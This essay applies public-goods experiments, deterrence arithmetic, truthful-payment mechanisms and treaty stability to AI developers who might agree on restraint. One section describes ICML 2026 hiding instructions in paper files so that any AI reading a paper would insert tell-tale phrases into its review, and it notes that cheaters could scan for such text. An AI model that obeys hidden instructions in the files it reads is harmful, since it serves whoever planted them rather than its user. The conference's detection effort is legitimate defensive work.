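Only four students matched the others exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the average they were responding to, which Fischbacher and colleagues think may explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. The free riders pull the average down, the conditional cooperators give slightly less than that average, and the next average is lower still. Cooperation can collapse this way even when most of the group would have been glad to continue it. The sample was small and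 the students earned only about $21 each, so the shares of a half and a third are rough figures for one group of undergraduates and weak evidence of how company boards divide.

### Paying to punish free riders

A conditional cooperator in this game can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts the other cooperators. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let people punish individual group members. Their 112 students played the same game for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and some played the punishment rounds first. In those rounds, students saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to anyone. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Assigning one point cost the punisher one token, three points cost 4 and ten points cost 30. The researchers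 kept some students in the same group throughout and reshuffled the others after every round.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | No punishment | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

When punishment came second, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had used it. The threat was credible and large enough to outweigh the gain from free riding. In the stable groups, a member who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44, which is 12 more than the 32 they would earn by contributing everything too, but 6.8 points would cut their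 earnings to about 14.

Selfish people would never have punished anyone, because the punisher pays while the benefit goes to everyone who later plays with the punished free rider. Punishing is therefore itself a contribution to a public good. Students in the reshuffled groups punished free riders even though they had almost no chance of benefiting themselves. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders.

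Larger contributions do not guarantee that a group ends up richer, because each punishment reduces the wealth of both the punisher and the person punished. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game. The versions varied in 14 features, including group size, the number of rounds and whether members could talk, and came in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what people had. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes fully, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second round of experiments the fall was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could just about have been chance.

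Punishment raised earnings by 43 percent in some settings and cut them by 44 percent in others, a variation that the averages hide. Whether members could communicate was the best single predictor of how well punishment would work, though most of the features mattered in combination. A group designing a rule therefore has reason to prefer penalties it rarely has to impose, because a credible threat costs very little and the losses come from carrying it out.

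### Letting the middle vote decide for everyone

A vote can deal with all free riders at once, whereas punishment works on them one at a time. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested voting in a game designed to make selfish votes harmful. Groups of five, called generations, drew on a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation, but if it took more, all later generations got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another one.

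When members decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet in most groups, a minority used up the pool. Of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation, only 4 survived the first, and no full pool reached the fourth.

In another 20 pools, each member proposed an amount and everyone had to take the median, the third highest of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

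The difference was so large because the median vote requires fewer cooperators to preserve the pool. Suppose that cooperators take 10, defectors take 20, and each of the five members independently has a 68 percent chance of being a cooperator. Under individual choice, one defector is enough to exhaust the pool, so it survives only if all five cooperate, which happens about 15 percent of the time (0.68⁵). Under the median vote, three cooperators are enough, which happens about 81 percent of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 percent, and at that level a group has a cooperative majority almost 99 percent of the time. Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise to conditional cooperators, who no longer had to fear that their restraint would be wasted.

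They then tested a weaker vote in 20 more pools. Only three of the five members in each group voted and were bound by the median of their proposals, while the other two took whatever they liked without learning the result. In a simulation of 10,000 pools over 15 generations, based on the participants' actual decisions, 1.5 percent of pools survived under the partial vote, compared with 84 percent under the full one. Two unbound members can ruin a pool by themselves, and because the three voters know this, they have less reason to hold back.

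The groups in this experiment faced a harder problem than nine selfish developers who would all gain from a universal rule. The benefits of restraint went entirely to later groups, so a selfish member's best vote was to take everything. The cooperative majority had to outvote people whom the rule made worse off. This makes the result more impressive, but the result also depends on having such a majority. When the researchers required more restraint by lowering the safe limit from 50 units to 40 and then to 30, each step cut a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

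### How large a penalty has to be

Nobody in the pool experiment could cheat, because the median automatically became everyone's share. Outside the laboratory people can vote for a rule and then break it. Suppose that the nine developers have passed a rule for all and eight of them comply. The ninth gets 3 if it complies too and 8 if it secretly carries on. Let p be the chance that an inspector catches it and F the penalty it then pays. Breaking the rule is worth 8 − pF on average, so complying is the better choice when

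3 > 8 − pF, that is, when pF > 5.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 1% | 500 |

The threshold of 5 doesn't depend on how many other developers comply. In general, it equals c − b, the cost of restraint minus the developer's own share of the benefit. A penalty above this threshold makes compliance the better choice for a selfish developer, even one that expects its rivals to cheat.

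Smaller penalties can deter conditional cooperators, who keep their word as long as others do. Suppose a developer's managers would dislike cheating on rivals who keep their word as much as they would dislike a loss of 4. Then the expected penalty, pF, has to exceed only 1, so at a 25 percent chance of detection a penalty of just over 4 is enough. But if the managers come to believe that their rivals are cheating too, that reluctance disappears and the necessary penalty goes back above 20. Visible enforcement therefore deters selfish developers and also reassures the others that their rivals are complying.

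Large penalties can also harm developers that comply, because inspectors make mistakes. Let q be the chance that inspectors punish a compliant developer. Complying is now worth 3 − qF, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 5. With p at 25 percent and q at 5 percent, the penalty must exceed 25 instead of 20, and a compliant developer loses, on average, 1.25 of the 3 it gained from the rule. If q rises to 15 percent, the penalty must exceed 50 and the average loss is 7.5, so developers would do better with no rule. With p still at 25 percent, the rule is worth having only if q stays below about 9 percent.

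A company cannot pay more than it has, which limits how much the threat of a penalty can deter it. If detection is very unlikely, the penalty needed to deter a violation may be more than the company has, and better inspection is then the only remedy.

### A conference offers two rules

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried out most of these ideas on its own members. It received 24,661 papers and relied on 17,886 volunteer reviewers, many of whom had submitted papers themselves. A reviewer who leaves the work to a chatbot saves hours, and the paper's authors suffer if the review is bad. When reviewers submit their own papers, they usually want a careful human to review them.

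ICML had banned AI in reviewing the year before, but for 2026 it offered two policies. Policy A prohibited large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at every stage, except for incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, and to polish a review. These reviewers still could not ask AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft of the review.

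*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of past reviewers that the conference's program chairs ran in November 2025. Of the 1,100 people contacted, 150 replied. Several asked why a complete ban on LLMs was not among the options, so the organisers asked another 500 people about one, and 74 replied. About 40 percent of the 74 strongly preferred the ban as reviewers, while about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half would have required the ban for their own papers when answering as authors. The gap is in the direction we would expect if people wanted more restraint from others than from themselves, but 74 replies are too few to establish a difference of ten points.

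The organisers concluded that either policy on its own would alienate a large part of the field, so they let authors require the ban for their papers or allow either policy. Reviewers could state which policy they preferred or accept both, but any reviewer whose own paper required the ban had to be willing to review without AI.

Under this reciprocity rule, authors could no longer openly choose the top option in the nine developers' ranking. The rule required authors who wanted AI-free reviews to stop using AI to review other people's papers, which they could otherwise have continued to do. The survey respondents overwhelmingly thought this fair, and Agarwal and colleagues hoped that people who considered the rule fair would be more inclined to obey it.

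Demand for the ban was lower than the surveys had suggested. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required the ban for 29.4 percent of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2 percent preferred the ban, 33.9 percent preferred the permissive policy and 49.9 percent would accept either. People with strong objections to AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Some may also have reconsidered once demanding AI-free review committed them to real work, although the survey had reminded them of that condition.

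So many reviewers were flexible that the organisers never had to impose the ban on anyone who had strongly preferred to use AI. Kim and colleagues count 486 other reviewers who had no say, because they were invited while reviewing was already under way and had to follow the ban to take part.

### Who broke the ban

The organisers put instructions in each paper's file, invisible to human readers, that told any AI to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. A person then checked every review containing the phrases. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March. The organisers had detected AI use in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed to review without it. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as the designated author of a submission, and the conference rejected their 497 papers. It also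 deleted the 795 reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

In this example, these 506 people count as defectors. None had an exemption, and all had accepted the ban when they could have asked for the other policy. Reciprocity had prevented them from getting the best payoff openly, but they could still get it by breaking the ban in secret.

It is harder to say whether they were also hypocrites. A reviewer who demanded AI-free reviews for their own paper and then used AI to review someone else's took the advantage that the reciprocity rule was meant to deny them. But a reviewer who had ticked "either" and was assigned the ban broke a promise without necessarily having asked anyone else for restraint. Agarwal and colleagues did not report how many reviewers were in each group, and they declined to judge anyone's intentions.

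The 795 reviews are a minimum. The hidden phrases exposed people who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, but would usually have missed anyone who rewrote the answer or gave the chatbot only their own notes. Kim and colleagues compared three measures of AI use under the two policies.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
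| Reviewers who reported using AI, in an anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that software classed as fully human-written (reviewers assigned at random) | 48.2% | 35.4% |

The survey probably understates how many people broke the ban, because participation was voluntary, it excluded everyone the conference had already caught, and people do not always admit to breaking rules, even anonymously. The detection software, Pangram, may overstate the number, because such programs make errors and can misclassify light polishing as machine writing. The true share of violators could be far from either figure, but it is clearly many times the share caught using hidden phrases.

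Pangram's figures are still useful for judging the ban's effect. They come from reviewers who had said they would accept either policy. The organisers then assigned each reviewer a policy at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The ban raised the share of fully human-written reviews by about 13 percentage points, but many reviewers ignored it.

### Why the penalty did not deter them

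A paper can represent months of work, so losing one far outweighs saving a few hours. By the deterrence condition, even a modest chance of detection should have been enough to prevent violations. But that chance varied enormously with the kind of violation. In the organisers' tests, most AI models followed the hidden instructions more than 80 percent of the time, so a reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's answer unchanged ran a very high risk of being caught. With the nine developers' numbers, a penalty of 6.25 would deter someone facing those odds. For a reviewer who used a chatbot to tidy up a few sentences, the risk was close to zero, so no penalty would have been large enough.

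The method was also public for almost the whole reviewing period, so anyone who carefully weighed the odds could have learned of the trap and avoided it. The people it caught were therefore more likely to be careless, hurried or badly informed than calculating, and a threat has little effect on people who have not noticed it.

Reviewers who escaped detection but admitted breaking either policy often blamed their workload or said they had been unsure what was allowed. Confusion was probably a bigger factor under the permissive policy, where 36.5 percent of reviewers reported at least one forbidden use. Allowing more uses did not end violations, because it replaced a simple rule with a complicated one. Academics are not unusual in breaking rules on AI use. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 employees in which about half said they had used AI in ways their employer prohibited.

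Some reviewers may also have felt that they were doing no harm, as people tend to feel about their own use of ChatGPT, and the available measures suggest they were mostly right. The organisers randomly chose a tenth of the papers whose authors had allowed AI and had them reviewed under the ban instead. They accepted 27 percent of those papers and 26.5 percent of the rest, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer. Widespread cheating must have blurred the comparison somewhat. The comparison also leaves out many authors' concern that a company's chatbot would read their unpublished work without their consent.

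### What enforcement cost

The penalties affected more people than the 506. Co-authors lost papers because of a colleague's review, and the conference's area chairs, who manage each paper's review, had to find replacements for the deleted reviews. Punishing co-authors may have some deterrent value, since it gives them a reason to ask about a colleague's reviewing, but most of them had done nothing wrong.

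False accusations were not a serious problem. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000, which makes q practically zero in the deterrence formula. To keep that chance so low, they let most violations go unpunished. A more sensitive detector such as Pangram would have caught more people but also wrongly accused some who had kept their word.

Hidden traps can do other damage. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used the same technique in 2026, and The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. Auer objects that treating reviewers as suspects erodes the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, defends the method as workable. The experiments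 on conditional cooperation give some support to both positions. They suggest that people behave better when they expect others to, so a trap that makes cheating look common could encourage more of it, but a rule that nobody enforces also leads people to expect cheating, though more slowly.

The essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* dismisses the exercise as absurd. It argues that conferences have given reviewers so much work that they will naturally pass it to machines, and predicts that next year's rule-breakers will first scan papers for hidden instructions. That prediction is plausible, and such scanning would lower the chance of detecting people who plan ahead. The workload complaint also bears on the deterrence condition, because anything that makes restraint less burdensome lowers c and therefore the penalty needed. If c were 3 instead of 6 for each developer, breaking the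 rule would gain a developer only 2, and a penalty just above 8 would be enough at a 25 percent chance of detection.

ICML had advantages that anyone trying to restrain AI developers would lack. It could read every review, but a company can hide dangerous work, and governments find it even harder to check on one another. The stakes were also low, since members who cheated could save a few hours and, at worst, lose papers that they could submit elsewhere. Most importantly, ICML could reserve a guarantee of AI-free review for authors who were willing to review without AI themselves, whereas safety from a worldwide disaster is a public good and cannot be limited to those who accept restrictions.

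## Why voluntary payment and voluntary membership fall short

ICML's reciprocity rule showed which authors wanted AI-free reviews enough to give something up for them. AI developers that want to fund safety jointly have no such test. To apply Samuelson's rule, they must add up how much each of them values the safety, but each valuation is private, and a developer may gain by misreporting its own.

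Suppose three developers are considering an independent body to test their models for dangerous abilities. It would cost 30, split equally, and would be worth 20 to the first developer, 12 to the second and 4 to the third. The total value is 36, so they should build it, and together they would gain 6.

Asking the developers for the three figures doesn't work, because they can have a reason to lie. The first developer would gain 10 after paying its share, so it can ensure the project goes ahead by announcing a value of 100. The third would lose 6, so it has a reason to announce that the body would do it great harm. Spiegel's *Clarke-Groves mechanisms for optimal provision of public goods* shows that when two people split a cost equally, they generally have a reason to lie unless their tastes are identical.

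Charging each developer in proportion to its announced value would still reward lying, but by understating the value instead of overstating it. If all three answered honestly, the first developer would pay 16.67. If it announced 14 instead, the total would still reach 30 and it would pay only 14. But if the second developer also understated its value slightly, the total would fall below 30, and they would lose a body that all three would have been glad to have at the payments set by honest answers.

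### A charge for changing the outcome

Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) independently found a way to make honesty serve each participant's own interest. In one version, the pivotal mechanism, a participant pays extra only if its answer changes the group's decision, and the extra charge equals the loss the change causes everyone else.

| Developer | Value | Share of cost | Net gain | Net gain of the other two | Extra charge | Final result |
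|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 10 | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 10 | −6 | 12 | 0 | −6 |

Without the first developer's answer, the other two would reject the project because building it would cost them a combined 4. The first developer's answer reverses that decision, so that developer pays 4. Neither of the other two changes the outcome, so neither pays anything extra.

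The first developer's charge depends only on the other two answers, so announcing a smaller value cannot lower it. Its announcement only affects whether it tips the decision. Tipping it takes an announcement of at least 14, and the developer's total bill is then exactly 14. If the body were really worth 13 to it, exaggerating enough to tip the decision would leave it 1 worse off. The third developer could stop the project by announcing that the body would harm it by more than 2, but it would save 6 and owe the 12 that the others lost. Each developer therefore does best by announcing its true value whatever the others announce, which game theorists call a dominant strategy.

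The group doesn't need the extra 4 for construction, but returning it would give developers a reason to misstate their values. Suppose the second and third developers each received half of it. The first developer's charge is the 20 that the other two owe for construction minus the total value those two announce. By announcing 0 instead of 4, the third would raise that charge to 8 and its own rebate to 4. The second has the same incentive to understate its value, and if it announced 8 while the third announced 0, the total for all three would be 28 and the group would abandon the project. Refunding the first developer instead would let it exaggerate its value for free.

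The waste per person is smaller in a large group. *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* gives the example of three friends planning a party, who would ideally like 20, 40 and 60 guests. The mechanism sets the number at 40 and collects 100 dollars from each of the two friends whose preferences changed the number. None of the friends can get this money back, so the waste is about 67 dollars per person. With 21 hosts in the same proportions, the total waste is 140 dollars, or less than 7 dollars per person. There are too few leading AI companies for them to count on such a reduction.

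The third developer's loss of 6 is a bigger obstacle. The body is worth a combined 32 to the other two, so they could build it without the third. They couldn't split the cost equally, though, because the second wouldn't pay 15 for something worth 12 to it. The third would then get protection worth 4 without paying, so it will refuse to take part if it can.

Spiegel describes a more generous version, in which each participant pays the full cost minus what the others say the project is worth to them. Here the first developer would pay 14, the second would pay 6 and the third would receive 2. Each would end up 6 better off, so all three would join. But their payments would total only 18, and someone outside the group would have to pay the other 12.

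### Honest answers, good decisions and balanced books

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that a better payment formula cannot remove this difficulty. If participants can measure every outcome in money and could place any value on it, no rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy can always choose the outcome with the highest total value and also have payments that sum to zero. This is because, as *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) explains, every rule that guarantees honest answers and efficient choices belongs to the family Groves discovered, and in many settings no rule in that family has payments that sum to zero.

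Voluntary participation makes the problem harder because nobody may end up worse off than without the project. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, restates the result under this condition, where no honest and efficient rule can even guarantee to avoid a deficit. In the testing body example, the pivotal mechanism covers the cost but the third developer loses 6, while Spiegel's version leaves no developer worse off but needs 12 from outside.

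Nakamura also works out how much information would remove the obstacle. Suppose an administrator doesn't know what the body is worth to any one developer but knows that their total gain from it lies between 4 and 6. The administrator could use Spiegel's payments and add a flat fee of 4 for each developer. Here the total gain is 6, so the three would pay 18, 10 and 2, exactly 30 in all, and each would gain 2. If the total gain were 5, each would gain 1, with 2 left over. Making the payments balance in every case would require knowing the exact total.

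The administrator's estimate has to be more precise as the group gets larger. For three developers, its lower limit must be at least two-thirds of its upper limit, and for nine, at least eight-ninths. Nobody can estimate the value of avoiding an AI disaster that closely when experts disagree about whether the danger is large or small.

A group could instead accept some bad decisions. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) proves that even if values lie within known limits, an honest and balanced rule that doesn't use chance or favour particular options must ignore at least one participant's preferences. That participant can collect the others' extra charges, because it has no influence on the decision and so no reason to lie. The three developers would build the testing body if they ignored the third, but if they ignored the first, the other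 two would reject it and the group would forgo a gain of 6. The worst-case loss per participant shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of participants, but a group of three can still make a serious mistake if it ignores the member with the most at stake.

Another option is to weaken the requirement, so that honesty only has to be the best policy on average, provided that the others are honest too. A rule can achieve this if everyone knows how likely each possible set of values is. Nath and Sandholm note that efficient decisions are then compatible with a balanced budget. But *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* points out that some participants may still expect to lose by taking part.

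### A veto for everyone

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups that must agree unanimously on a yes-or-no decision. Each member privately knows how much a yes is worth to it, and these values are statistically independent across members. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as its membership grows. They also give an example in which the probability falls to zero even though every member knows that yes is the efficient answer.

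Suppose a testing body for a large industry costs 10 per company and is worth either 4 or 20 to each, with equal probability. The average value is 12, so the total benefit almost certainly exceeds the cost. But a company that values the body at 4 will veto any plan that charges it more than 4. With thousands of companies, what one company reports almost never affects the decision, so a company that values the body at 20 can safely report 4 and pay the lower charge. The group can then collect no more than 4 from each company, which doesn't cover the cost of 10.

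These assumptions affect how well the result applies to AI. Nine developers are not a large group, so the result is more relevant to agreements that would need the consent of thousands of companies. Developers' values are probably not independent either, because they all depend partly on how dangerous the technology is. A designer could therefore, in principle, use one developer's answer to check another's, which weakens the result. The main obstacle is the requirement for unanimous consent, which a government with the power to tax does not need. Such a government can build the testing body and leave the third developer 6 worse off, which may be fair if the public gains, but is no longer voluntary.

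### Staying away from the meeting

Most of this theory assumes that a member who vetoes a plan goes without its benefit. But a developer can ignore a safety agreement and still be safer because others follow it. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) uses this kind of free riding to challenge the Coase theorem, which claims that people who can bargain and enforce contracts at no cost will always reach an efficient deal. The paper argues that truly voluntary bargaining has two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then only those who chose to do so bargain.

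The nine developers could meet to discuss holding back, with each deciding whether to attend. Those who attend would agree to hold back if there were at least seven of them, the smallest number that gains by it. Each developer would prefer that seven others attend while it stays away. If all nine decide independently and have the same probability of attending, the only probability above zero at which none would gain by changing its decision is about 39 percent. Seven or more would then attend only 2.3 percent of the time.

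Even that small hope depends on attendance being free. If attending costs 0.005, less than a thousandth of the cost of holding back, all nine stay home unless they can agree beforehand who will go. Dixit and Olson likewise find that outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that very small bargaining costs can destroy an efficient outcome. They conclude that restoring efficiency takes a kind of coercion.

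Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, similarly criticize payment schemes for assuming that everyone will participate. The schemes, which economists had designed by the late 1970s, paid for the right amount of a public good with a balanced budget, using a weaker test of stability than dominant strategies. Many thought these designs had solved the free-rider problem in theory. In 1999, Saijo and Yamato showed that full participation can break down even among identical people, and in 2008 they extended the result to people with different tastes and wealth.

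In one of Saijo and Yamato's examples, two people start with 3 and 4 units of wealth. If both join the scheme, each keeps 1 unit, and together they pay for 5 units of the public good. If the first person stays out, she keeps all 3 of her units and benefits from the 3 units of the public good that the second pays for alone. Her satisfaction, on their scale, rises from 4.22 to 5.20. If the first person joins, the second also does better by staying out, and his satisfaction rises from 5.83 to 6.08. As the number of people grows, the range of cases in which everyone would join shrinks and eventually vanishes.

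### An agreement that stops at seven

Economists who study environmental treaties call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace this test to a 1983 analysis of price-fixing cartels, which also have to keep members from leaving. The table applies the test to the nine developers. Six members would only break even, and the assumption in the table is that they leave, because even the smallest running cost would make membership a loss.

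| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joins gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 8 | – | – |

Only an agreement of seven developers both operates and is stable. A member that left would end the agreement and get 0 instead of 1, and an outsider that joined would get 2 instead of 7. The nine developers then get 21 in total, instead of the 27 they would get if all joined.

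Seven out of nine is a higher share than the treaty models predict. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the early models typically produced agreements of two or three countries, and a later one put the limit at four under common assumptions about costs and benefits. In models where countries differ, large agreements can be stable, but mainly when their members contribute little.

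An agreement can attract fewer members when more is at stake. If each developer's restraint were worth 2 to everyone instead of 1, four members would be enough for those members to gain, and the agreement would stop growing there. It would capture 44 percent of the possible benefit, compared with 78 percent in the original example. Similarly, in the treaty models, cooperation is lowest where it would be most valuable. A greater shared danger from AI therefore does not by itself bring more developers into an agreement, because it also makes a small group more willing to act without the rest.

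### All nine or nothing

Whether a developer does better by joining depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. If it expects at least seven others to go ahead, it does better by refusing. If it expects its refusal to make the agreement collapse, it does better by joining and getting 3 instead of 0. A minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once a stated number have joined, is meant to create the second expectation. With the number set at nine, any single refusal leaves everyone with 0, so all nine join and get 3 each.

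A developer that wants to free-ride might still vote for such a clause. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries accept a rule that limits their own chances to free-ride. In their model, countries choose the minimum before deciding whether to join. In the nine-developer example, a developer that doesn't know whether it will be among the seven or the two expects 2.33 on average without a clause and 3 with one. A developer confident of being left outside expects 7 without the clause, so it will oppose it.

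The clause is weak because one developer can still refuse to join. The other eight can then let the agreement lapse and get 0, or sign a new one among themselves and get 2 each, so they have good reason to sign. The refuser gets 8 if they do, and it can see this in advance. Assuming that the other eight have all joined, refusing is the better choice for a developer that thinks there is more than a three-in-eight chance that they will go ahead without it. If several developers refuse for this reason, too few may remain, and everybody loses.

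A requirement of eight members has the same flaw, because seven would still gain by going ahead without the eighth. Only a requirement of seven is credible on its own, and it achieves no more than the developers would have achieved without a clause. The requirement of nine is credible only if the remaining eight cannot easily make a new agreement. A law might forbid one, or each developer might have deposited money that it forfeits if it holds back under any other agreement. Carraro and colleagues find that an agreement held together by a binding clause can still leave some countries out.

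An exit fee is another way to keep members. In a model by Grabisch and colleagues, countries join and leave one at a time, and charging them to leave can produce a larger stable agreement. A fee above 5 would keep all nine developers in once they had joined. But it would not attract a developer that had never joined, and might deter it. Someone must also be able to collect the fee, and countries have simply left climate treaties, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol.

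### Pledges, payments and penalties

In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) divide the solutions to collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by communities, and expect AI to need a mixture. An assurance contract is a simple form of self-organisation in which each person makes a pledge that takes effect only if enough others make it too. If too few do, everyone gets back any money they paid. An AI company that offers to pause if its rivals do the same is proposing something similar.

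The contract removes one of the two reasons for carrying on, because a developer that pledges can't end up holding back alone and losing 5. But a developer can still stay out and hope that others will fill the quota. If the quota is seven, a developer that expects seven others to pledge does better by staying out. With a quota of nine, pledging never leaves it worse off, though the quota must again be one that the others won't abandon. Assurance contracts therefore suit developers that would cooperate if they trusted the rest, like the half of Fischbacher's students who gave more when others did, but they do much less to bring in those that would rather free-ride.

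Members could also pay outsiders to join. When an eighth developer joins, it gives up 5, while the seven existing members gain a total of 7. They could pay it 5.25, and everyone would be better off. But the newcomer would then have 7.25 and each existing member 1.25, so every developer would want to wait for an offer. These payments only work if the first seven have committed to staying.

Members could also be given something that outsiders can't have, such as access to a shared testing laboratory. This is one of the selective incentives that Olson thought large groups needed. Access would have to be worth more than 5 to attract the eighth developer. The laboratory must also remain closed to outsiders, and *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows why it may not. Some people profit by staying out while others build a shared facility and then negotiating access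 to it. Suppose access is worth 6. A developer that joins the seven gets 8 in all. If it stays out and later buys access for 3, it gets 10, and the members welcome the money because the laboratory is already built. A second objection is that refusing to test an outsider's AI models may endanger the members too.

Trade penalties make staying out less attractive, but again they must total more than 5 to make joining the better choice. Suppose each member cuts its business with outsiders, so that each outsider loses 1 for every member. An outsider facing four members would lose 4 and still prefer to stay out. With six members, it would lose 6 and do better to join. The penalties turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which the agreement fails if it starts too small and grows to include everyone if it starts large enough. An assurance contract with a quota of seven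 could secure enough initial members, and penalties could then lead the last two to join.

But the members must be willing to impose the penalties. Lost trade hurts them too, and each gains only 1 when another developer joins. Like the students who paid to punish free riders, each member would prefer that the others do the punishing. An outsider that sells something the members badly need, such as the best computer chips, may never face a penalty.

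### Making the whole industry insure itself

One proposal for frontier AI would use the law to get around the problem of membership. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that governments should require the leading developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has a professional interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

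Insurance may make developers less careful because someone else pays for the damage, a problem insurers call moral hazard. But an insurer that stands to lose billions also has a strong reason to inspect its customers, refuse cover to reckless ones and pay for safety research. Trout expects this incentive to outweigh the moral hazard only under certain conditions. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that cover for small, frequent spills sometimes leads to more pollution, while cover for disasters such as major oil spills tends to reduce them.

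Members of the mutual pay for one another's disasters, so they have a reason to watch one another. The mutual would also capture more of the benefit of safety research, most of which goes to rivals when a company does the research alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to the nuclear industry, where a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has been critical to self-regulation. The paper also suggests that when an AI disaster would bankrupt the company responsible, the rest of the industry should pay what that company can't.

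Whether the scheme solved the original problem would depend on how the insurer set its premiums. Suppose the added safety in the nine-developer example takes the form of lower claims, so that each developer that holds back saves the mutual 9. If all members pay the same premium, each saves 1, including the developer that spent 6 to hold back, so its incentive is as weak as before. If the mutual gives the whole saving to that developer, it gains 3 by holding back. For this reason, Trout warns against funds that collect a flat fee, such as the American oil-spill fund, which levies a fixed tax per barrel. American Nuclear Insurers, by contrast, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

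Trout would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. Without that ban, a developer could meet the mandate without sharing its risk with anyone. The mandate would cover only catastrophes, since customers already punish companies for ordinary faults in their products.

The difficulty of pricing the risk is a strong objection to the plan. Insurers have coped well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure exactly, such as nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, including the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout replies that markets and governments didn't foresee those either, and that pricing improves once insurers start to take a danger seriously. That reply is reasonable for a severe but recoverable accident, but it doesn't help with a disaster so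 large that no insurer would survive to pay. A company also has little financial reason to insure against a disaster that would leave nobody alive to make a claim.

Financial pressure may also have less effect on AI companies than on the owners of power plants. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. They seem to believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will decide the future, which would make a higher premium a small price to pay. The insurer would then have to rely on its power to refuse cover, which stops a developer only if the law forbids operating without insurance. Such a law applies only to companies within the country that passes it, so a developer abroad could still benefit from the added safety without paying a premium.

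## What happens when a majority votes on who is exempt

A law can bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, but somebody has to decide whom the law covers. When the nine developers voted on a universal rule, they could only accept or reject it, and all nine gained by accepting. Members of a real legislature can also propose amendments that make the rule stricter or weaker for everyone, or that exempt particular developers. Majority voting works fairly well for amendments about strictness but badly for exemptions.

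### Voting on how strict a rule should be

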